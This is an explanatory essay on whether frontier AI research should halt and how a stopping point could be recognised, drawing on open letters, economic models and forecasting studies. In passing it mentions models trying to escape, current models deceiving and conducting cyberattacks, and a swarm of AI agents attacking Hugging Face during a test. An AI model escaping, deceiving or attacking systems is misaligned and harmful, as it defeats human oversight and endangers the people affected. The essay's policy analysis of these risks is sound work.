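# Whether AI research should halt at some point, and how that point could be recognised in time

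## What a halt would cover, and who has proposed one

A halt to AI research is any stop, temporary or permanent, to a defined kind of work on artificial intelligence. Most of the debated proposals concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. On 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt development of advanced systems. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

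Whether to halt AI research depends on whether there is a point past which more capable AI is too dangerous to build, and whether anyone could tell that the point was near before passing it. People who believe such a point exists can wait for it if they expect to recognise it in time. Otherwise, they have to stop early or risk passing it.

### The stages at which a halt could apply

Building a frontier model starts with pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities. The developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts that data well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

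In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that he and his colleagues there first felt confident in mid-2023 that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written chain of thought. A model can therefore gain a good deal of ability after pretraining, and a halt on pretraining alone would still allow developers to improve models this way.

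The developer then runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do specified things, such as help to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Staff also use the model inside the company, often before any customer sees it, including for research on the next model. If AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Finally, the developer releases the model to the public.

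What a halt can prevent depends on when it falls in this sequence. Luisa Rodriguez, in a 2026 podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects to late checks because the model already exists by then, so hackers could steal it, or a capable enough model might try to escape on its own. Stopping before pretraining avoids that problem, but the decision then has to rest on a forecast because there is no model to test.

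### What "halting AI research" can mean

A halt to AI research could cover very different amounts of activity. The widest version would stop all AI research, including work on small models and medical imaging, and none of the open letters that have shaped the debate would go that far. A narrower halt would stop the training of models above some level. A still narrower one would stop AI systems from doing AI research but let human researchers continue. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a small version of this that Anthropic has adopted for itself, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving its successors. A halt on release alone would keep a model from the public but let the company continue running it internally.

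Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while everyone kept using today's. People who hear "stop AI" often imagine losing the chatbot they use.

Proposals differ in duration too. A pause is a halt meant to end after a set time or when a stated condition is met, and a moratorium is a pause that a whole research community observes, by agreement or by law. A pause of fixed length ends on its date even if the problems that prompted it remain unsolved, while a conditional pause could last a week or forever. A few people argue, in effect, for stopping permanently at some level. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence something that by definition "we could neither understand nor control". If that definition is right, no safety result could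 justify resuming development.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes a September 2026 post in which Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." In practice, the two can overlap. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a pause in one narrow kind of research, meant to pace the field. Whether a measure counts as a halt depends a lot on how broadly one defines the activity.

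### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule sets in advance what to measure, what result triggers a halt, who decides and what ends the halt. Rodriguez compares the idea to building a skyscraper. The construction company has to show that the building is safe before it adds floors, but nobody tells it to build at half speed. If engineers find a crack in the foundations, work stops until it is fixed.

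Such a rule needs several parts. The reason to stop is that the tower might fall on people, and the thing measured is the width of the crack. Suppose the tower would come down when the crack reached ten centimetres. That is the danger point, whether or not any engineer has worked it out. The city sets its threshold, the measured level at which the rule requires action, at one centimetre. The nine centimetres between them are the safety margin, which has to allow for slow inspections and inaccurate rulers. Somebody must make the decision, and it should not be the builder, who loses money each day the site is closed. Somebody must also be able to enforce the decision, say by withdrawing the permit. Finally, the rule needs a condition for resuming work, or the tower will stay half-finished indefinitely.

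For AI, the danger point is the level of capability at which continuing would actually be unacceptably risky. The closest thing AI has to a building code is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and, in some cases, to a halt. Rodriguez objects that each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can change the thresholds whenever it likes.

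### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the first of the letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. It said that it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". A footnote listed fields where society had already held back, including gain-of-function research, a form of dual-use research, whose results can be used for both benefit and harm.

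The open letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", does not specify how to measure power. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested using training compute as a proxy and cited the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s as a precedent. It also conceded that the governance reforms the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the proposed length of the pause had little to do with the time the reforms needed.

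That mismatch reduced support for the proposal even among people who feared AI. When Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing later in 2023, the organisers could not find one participant willing to defend the plain six-month version, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Companies would probably need six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could jump straight to much larger models when it ended, and a sudden jump is harder to debug than gradual progress. A rival who ignored the pause would catch up. The one benefit would be extra time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

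The Future of Life Institute's next proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, replaced a fixed time limit with conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025, and it now has more than 71,000 signatories.

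The signatories do not agree on what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a comment that Hardin reproduces, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, since it leaves open which activities the prohibition would forbid today. Set against the parts of a stopping rule, the two proposals have gaps in different places:

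| Part of the rule | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to stop | Profound risks to society, including loss of control | Risks from economic disempowerment to human extinction |
| Thing measured | Power of the model; training compute suggested as a stand-in | Performance against humans at cognitive tasks |
| Threshold | GPT-4 | Superintelligence |
| Safety margin | None stated | None stated |
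| Who decides | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Public verification, then a government moratorium | A prohibition, with no enforcer named |
| Condition for resuming | At least six months | Scientific consensus and public support |

The 2023 threshold was at least usable, because GPT-4 existed and people could compare other models with it. The 2025 threshold is superintelligence, which is the danger itself or close to it. A developer that stopped only after finding it had built a superintelligence would have stopped too late, so a workable ban would need an earlier marker, which the statement does not include.

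In the third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Their reasons were that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country would slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

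The letter asked for a way to slow automated research but did not ask anyone to use it, so people with very different views could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect trouble from automated research, but weaker evidence of which remedies they would accept. A rough count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) found that about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by 28 July, with Anthropic far ahead of the others.

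Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was small or overwhelming.

State legislators went further than the employees had. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately and work together until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

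### Four positions and their reasons

Few public figures say that AI research should never stop. President Donald Trump comes closest. He told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). His stated reason for refusing to slow down is that the United States must not give up its lead over China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, would let each company decide for itself when to stop. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that he told companies to "run as fast as you can" but also to stop if they feel a product is out of control.

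An older argument on this side does not depend on China. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) argued that a pause demands nearly perfect foresight, and quoted the economist Robin Hanson asking why anyone would design controls before knowing how future systems fail. Hanson's point was stronger then, because developers now have real failures to study, such as the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

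Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants AI research to halt now. He wrote in March 2023 that a six-month pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down", because he expects that continuing the research will kill everyone. Versions of this demand have since reached Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Representative Yassamin Ansari, citing warnings from the industry's own engineers, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Halting now would remove the need to recognise the right point to stop, but it would also forgo whatever good the research would have done.

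Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, holds the conditional position. Up to the Hugging Face attack, he opposed forcing a general slowdown because the tools for it were poor and it was too early. But he would require each laboratory to meet testing and safety standards, and any that failed would have to pause frontier training until it passed. He wants the machinery for a pause built early, since there will be no time to build it once the need is plain. A related idea, which Astral Codex Ten calls the surgical pause, is to stop just before dangerous AI arrives, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to experiment on. The difficulty, which the same post acknowledges, is that we might not know when dangerous AI is about to arrive.

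Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. He compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to doing human psychology on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so there is something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. These are mainly reasons why a halt would be undesirable, and they give less support to the claim that it is infeasible. The investor Michael Burry has called such appeals to slow down self-serving, since a slower race favours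 the companies already in front.

Even Amodei allows for a halt, writing in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He gives a reason for stopping, but no measurement or threshold by which the company could recognise when to stop.

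## When stopping is worth what it costs

A halt could be worthwhile long before anyone is convinced that safe AI is impossible, because it only has to prevent more harm, on average, than it causes.

The simplest test is to multiply the reduction in catastrophe risk from a pause by the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. The pause is worthwhile if the result is larger than the loss from the delay. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a future worth 100 years of present benefits, and a pause would give up one year of them. The pause would then have to cut the risk by more than one percentage point, because one percent of 100 years is one year. Lowering the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent would save two years in expectation and lose one, but lowering it only to 9.5 percent would leave a net loss of half a year.

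The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Someone who expects a year of safety research to lower the risk from 5 percent to 2 percent has a strong reason to pause. If they instead thought the risk was 90 percent and would stay there after a pause, they would have no reason to pause, though they would have plenty of reason to want a permanent halt.

Every number in the example is open to argument. Someone who counts only the 40 or so years that the average living person has left would need a one-year pause to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points, while someone who counts 10,000 years of future generations would accept a cut of a hundredth of a point. The pause may also forfeit much less than a year of benefits, since people could keep using today's models if only the training of frontier models stopped. But a pause could fail to reduce the risk, or even raise it if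 careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. By the example's numbers, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by ten points, and the tenth year of safety research may well achieve less than the first.

### Waiting in order to learn

A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous AI is. In a 1974 paper on preserving the environment, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters when a choice is irreversible. A society that leaves a valley wild can still dam it later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If people may learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it wild has an extra value, which economists call option value.

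Suppose a technology is worth 20 if it is harmless and does 100 of damage if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 10 percent. Adopting it at once is worth 8 on average. Now suppose that society loses 1 by waiting a year but learns whether the technology is harmful. Society can then adopt it only if it is harmless, which is worth 17 on average. Waiting is much better, even though adopting at once was already worthwhile. But if society learns nothing during the year, waiting only lowers the average value of adopting from 8 to 7.

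*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this idea in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where μ is the currently believed probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and L is what it loses by being stuck.

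The worked example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster, and a one-in-two chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60, because in this model a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Working through the formula shows that faster growth leads the safest sectors to start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones wait much longer.

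The result depends heavily on how people learn. In the model, they learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, so waiting always teaches them something. That is doubtful for a halt on AI research, because if nobody trains a more capable model, a year without disasters is no evidence that such a model would be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. Their model also describes the spread of a technology through the economy, and its disasters don't destroy the economy, so it supports a slow rollout more strongly than a halt to research. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* makes a narrower claim than the working paper, limiting the paradox about faster growth to cases where the damages are large.

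The economist Joshua Gans argues that in many situations, making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. That is plausible for harms a company could pay for, but liability does not help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. Usual estimates put a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If running advanced AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the gain, so society should carry on. At a 2 percent chance, the equivalent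 loss is 12 percent, so society should stop immediately.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should therefore stop AI research when consumption reaches the level c* where v(c*) = g/δ. Here v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, g is the growth that AI brings each year, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, v has to rise from 6 to 10 before stopping makes sense.

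How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. The stopping point in the model is therefore a level of wealth rather than a particular AI capability.

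Jones also worked out a version in which society takes the whole risk at once, and may get longer lives as well as growth. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
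| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from wealth. Longer life can justify more risk because it is the same kind of good that extinction takes away. At γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about one in twenty to more than one in four, so the case for continuing AI research depends much more on medical advances than on wealth.

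These figures may be too high. Jones counts a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, and notes that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include decisions about pausing. A correction in August 2025 reported a coding error in the table of best pauses, and the corrected code does favour pausing in some cases.

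### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes an ambitious version of the medical argument, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

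These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, waiting may be better than either. Bostrom derives a best launch date, which amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, the formula gives a launch at a risk of about 19 percent. The waits come out as follows:

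| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Launching at a 50 percent risk of extinction follows from Bostrom's assumptions, mad as it looks. If safety research lowers the risk by only 1 percent of its level a year, people die of other causes faster than the odds improve. But with one modest change, discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year, the wait in the same case becomes 29 years.

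The death rate in the model also makes the waits too short. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average if it stays constant. But about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people are not yet old. With 0.8 percent in his formula, the wait for a starting risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent grows from eight months to about 11 years. That overcorrects somewhat, since people would age during the wait, but on his own premises the correct wait is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

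Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research goes fastest just after AGI (artificial general intelligence) becomes possible, because researchers can then study the actual system. In most of the cases he tries, the best plan is to pause at that stage for some months or a few years before fully deploying the system. A pause now would improve safety less per year, and if it seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. In many cases, the best plan also involves speeding up AI research before that stage. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and abhorrent.

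The biggest objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it considers only the interests of people who are already alive. One reader commented on the online version that earlier generations reasoning this way would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sensible view. His 2003 work found that very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely and future generations counted. Even then, waiting is risky because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI against those other dangers, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

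The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient chooses for himself, while a single launch would impose the same gamble on everyone. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, as Jones and Bostrom both observe in different ways, but young people in comfortable circumstances have reason to wait.

### Whether a halt is easier to undo

Option value favours stopping when in doubt, because people can later lift a halt but cannot reverse an extinction. One objection is that a halt is irreversible for anyone who dies during it. About 62 million people die each year. AI would not save them all straight away, since new medicines need trials and take years to reach most of the world. But if the cures do eventually come, a one-year halt delays them all by a year, and the people they would have saved in that year die.

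Even if superintelligence would cure everything, a one-year pause would lose at most about sixty-two million lives, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. The pause therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The loss is smaller if ordinary medicine would have found some of the cures anyway, or if the halt exempts medical AI.

A halt might also outlast the reasons for it. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A government could keep postponing superintelligence in the same way. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, except where one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing. A halt under that kind of control would be the best at stopping rivals, but also the most likely to become permanent.

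The simple rule can account for the chance that a pause becomes permanent. Suppose a permanent ban would forfeit half the value of the future, and a one-year pause has a 4 percent chance of turning into one. In the example where the future is worth 100 years, that adds an expected loss of two years, so the pause now has to cut the risk by three percentage points instead of one. A later generation could still repeal the ban, which makes it less final than extinction, but how easily a halt can be reversed depends on its condition for resuming.

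Preparing for a halt without starting it, as Mowshowitz suggests, would avoid some of these drawbacks. *Radical Optionality* recommends similar preparation for AI regulation in general, to both optimists and pessimists about the technology, because governments that act too early may lock in bad rules.

### Why the models give no date

All these calculations need a figure for the risk, and nobody has a reliable one. Jones calls his own values "completely made up". Yet raising the annual risk from 1 percent to 2 percent changes his answer, at γ = 1, from running the AI for 40 years to stopping today. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, then doubled it to allow for lesser disasters.

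Experts' estimates vary widely around that middle figure. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula, someone who puts the initial risk at 5 percent should launch immediately, while someone who puts it at 99 percent should wait 16 years.

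More surveys would not settle this, because they collect opinions about something that has never happened. The rate of safety progress is just as uncertain and matters about as much. People also disagree about how much future generations count, and no experiment can resolve that.

In Bostrom's last model, developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, then launch or wait depending on the results instead of following a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. Deciding by test results does better on average than any date chosen beforehand, but the gains are small because he assumes crude tests, which can usually identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish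 a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from a 20 percent one.

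## The argument that no stopping point can be known in advance

If nobody can measure the risk from the next model, timing a halt to come just before the danger looks hopeless. Some writers go further and doubt that anyone could fix a stopping point beforehand at all. Their reasons, put together, make this argument:

1. New abilities arrive unpredictably, so nobody can say which model will be the first dangerous one.
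2. Each model is only a little more capable than the last, so no single step looks like the one to refuse.
3. No event will convince everyone at the same time that danger is near.
4. People learn about the danger from the same research that a halt would stop.
5. Nobody can separate the dangerous research from the rest.

Therefore, nobody can know in advance where to stop.

"Knowing where to stop" could mean knowing the danger point or choosing a threshold. The premises give good reasons to think nobody can know the danger point, but much weaker reasons against choosing a threshold, because people often set limits on dangers they can't locate exactly.

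### Predicting what the next model can do

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Researchers could not have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from small models. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the safety concern that a dangerous ability could appear in the same way, without warning.

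In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, at 90 percent it solves 35 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also contrasts the jumps in measures such as accuracy with the smooth curves underneath them.

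Scoring probably does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and still found a tipping point. It came when the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once.

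This dispute matters less for a stopping rule than it might seem, because the harm a model can do may jump even if its skill grows smoothly. A cyberattack, for example, usually fails if one step in ten fails. But if Schaeffer is right, evaluators who measure the individual steps have a chance of foreseeing the jump.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Details of the experiment could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that set the questions up differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that better techniques may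 overcome these problems.

A promising technique appeared in November 2026. Small models score zero on hard problems, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around this by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without any, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit a single curve to both:

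accuracy = L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the model's scale (the logarithm of its training compute or its size), H is the amount of help, and L and A are the lowest and highest accuracy the curve can reach. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the three β values are fitted to the data. A further constant stops the prediction from falling below a floor. With H set to zero, the formula predicts how well a larger model will do without help.

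In one case, the hints came from a stronger model that influenced each word of the answer. Using only models trained on up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers predicted the score of a model with a thousand times as much training compute to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 percent. The standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across three tests and several families of models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

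This is good evidence against the strong claim that abilities are unpredictable. But the method needs a verified solution to every problem, which nobody has for some of the most worrying tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on safety evaluations, and only one of their five model families was built as a consistent series from small to large. Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining add more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that they can leave models with similar training compute performing very differently.

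Even pretraining loss, the most predictable quantity in the field, takes work to forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found reliable trends in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after trying about 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, no trend was visible. Small errors still compound when researchers extend the trend to much larger models. These forecasts also cover only scores on existing tests, so they leave out any dangerous ability that nobody has thought of.

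Test scores have risen surprisingly fast. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced unfamiliar game-like puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. By late July the best score was 30 percent, and on 3 September the foundation reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. If a rule had required a halt at 50 percent, developers would have had about six weeks' notice after the July score, and with a threshold of 10 percent they might have had none. Solving these puzzles is not dangerous in itself, and developers may have trained hard for this kind of test, but they could train equally hard for dangerous skills.

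Expert forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, put it at 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute judged that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

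Someone setting a threshold can correct for forecasting errors that consistently run in one direction. If forecasters usually expect an ability later than it arrives, a halt should come earlier than they recommend. But the pattern may not last, and forecasters have also expected abilities too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

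### Small steps and vague boundaries

The second premise is a version of an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, the heap disappears. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to brains. Chimpanzee brains are much like human brains but about a quarter of the size, and nobody looking at the range of brains in between could have identified the one whose owners would eventually walk on the moon.

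The example shows how small steps can produce sudden abilities, because a gradual change in brain size led to an enormous change in ability. Without such a link, the first two premises are in tension, because a jump in abilities would make one of the steps large and perhaps worth refusing, while smooth growth would make each model a good guide to the next.

The comparison with evolution is limited because nobody tested each generation of apes before allowing the next, as developers could with AI systems. Humans also had roughly modern brains for a very long time before they built rockets, so the full effects of even this large a change took time to appear. AI might move much faster, but the brain example doesn't show that it would.

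Looking at each step separately can hide a large total risk. Suppose every new model carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer who considers only the next model will never see much reason to refuse it, but after 20 models the total risk is almost 10 percent. Hospitals avoid this mistake by adding up the radiation doses that staff receive from X-rays over the year and limiting the total. An AI regulator could set a similar limit on total risk if anyone had a reliable estimate of each model's risk.

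A usable line can be drawn even where the boundary is vague. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, and there is no speed at which driving suddenly turns from safe to deadly. Governments set speed limits anyway. A limit of 65 or 75 might work just as well as 70, but drivers and police need to know which number applies.

A sensible stopping point can be chosen without knowing where the danger is, even though a limit on AI, unlike a speed limit, could not rest on long experience of accidents. Take a game with a pack of ten cards, in which each of the nine good cards pays $1 and the one bad card costs $5 and ends the game. The first draw gains 40 cents on average. The odds get worse as good cards leave the pack, and by the fifth draw the average gain has fallen to zero. A player who has no idea where the bad card is should therefore stop after about four cards.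 If the bad card costs more than $9, the player should not draw at all.

The same uncertainty can lead people to set a limit deliberately low. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²², on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. By their estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount, so the limit is below models that people already use. People could keep using existing models under the agreement, but it would forbid many new ones that would probably have been harmless.

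### Why there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, but only 10 percent did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. People did not want to look foolish by panicking, and they took the calm of others as a sign that nothing was wrong.

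Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when the alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to go. He argues that AI will produce many warning signs but never a shared signal of this kind. However impressive an achievement is, someone can say that the task was easier than people thought, as many did when computers mastered chess.

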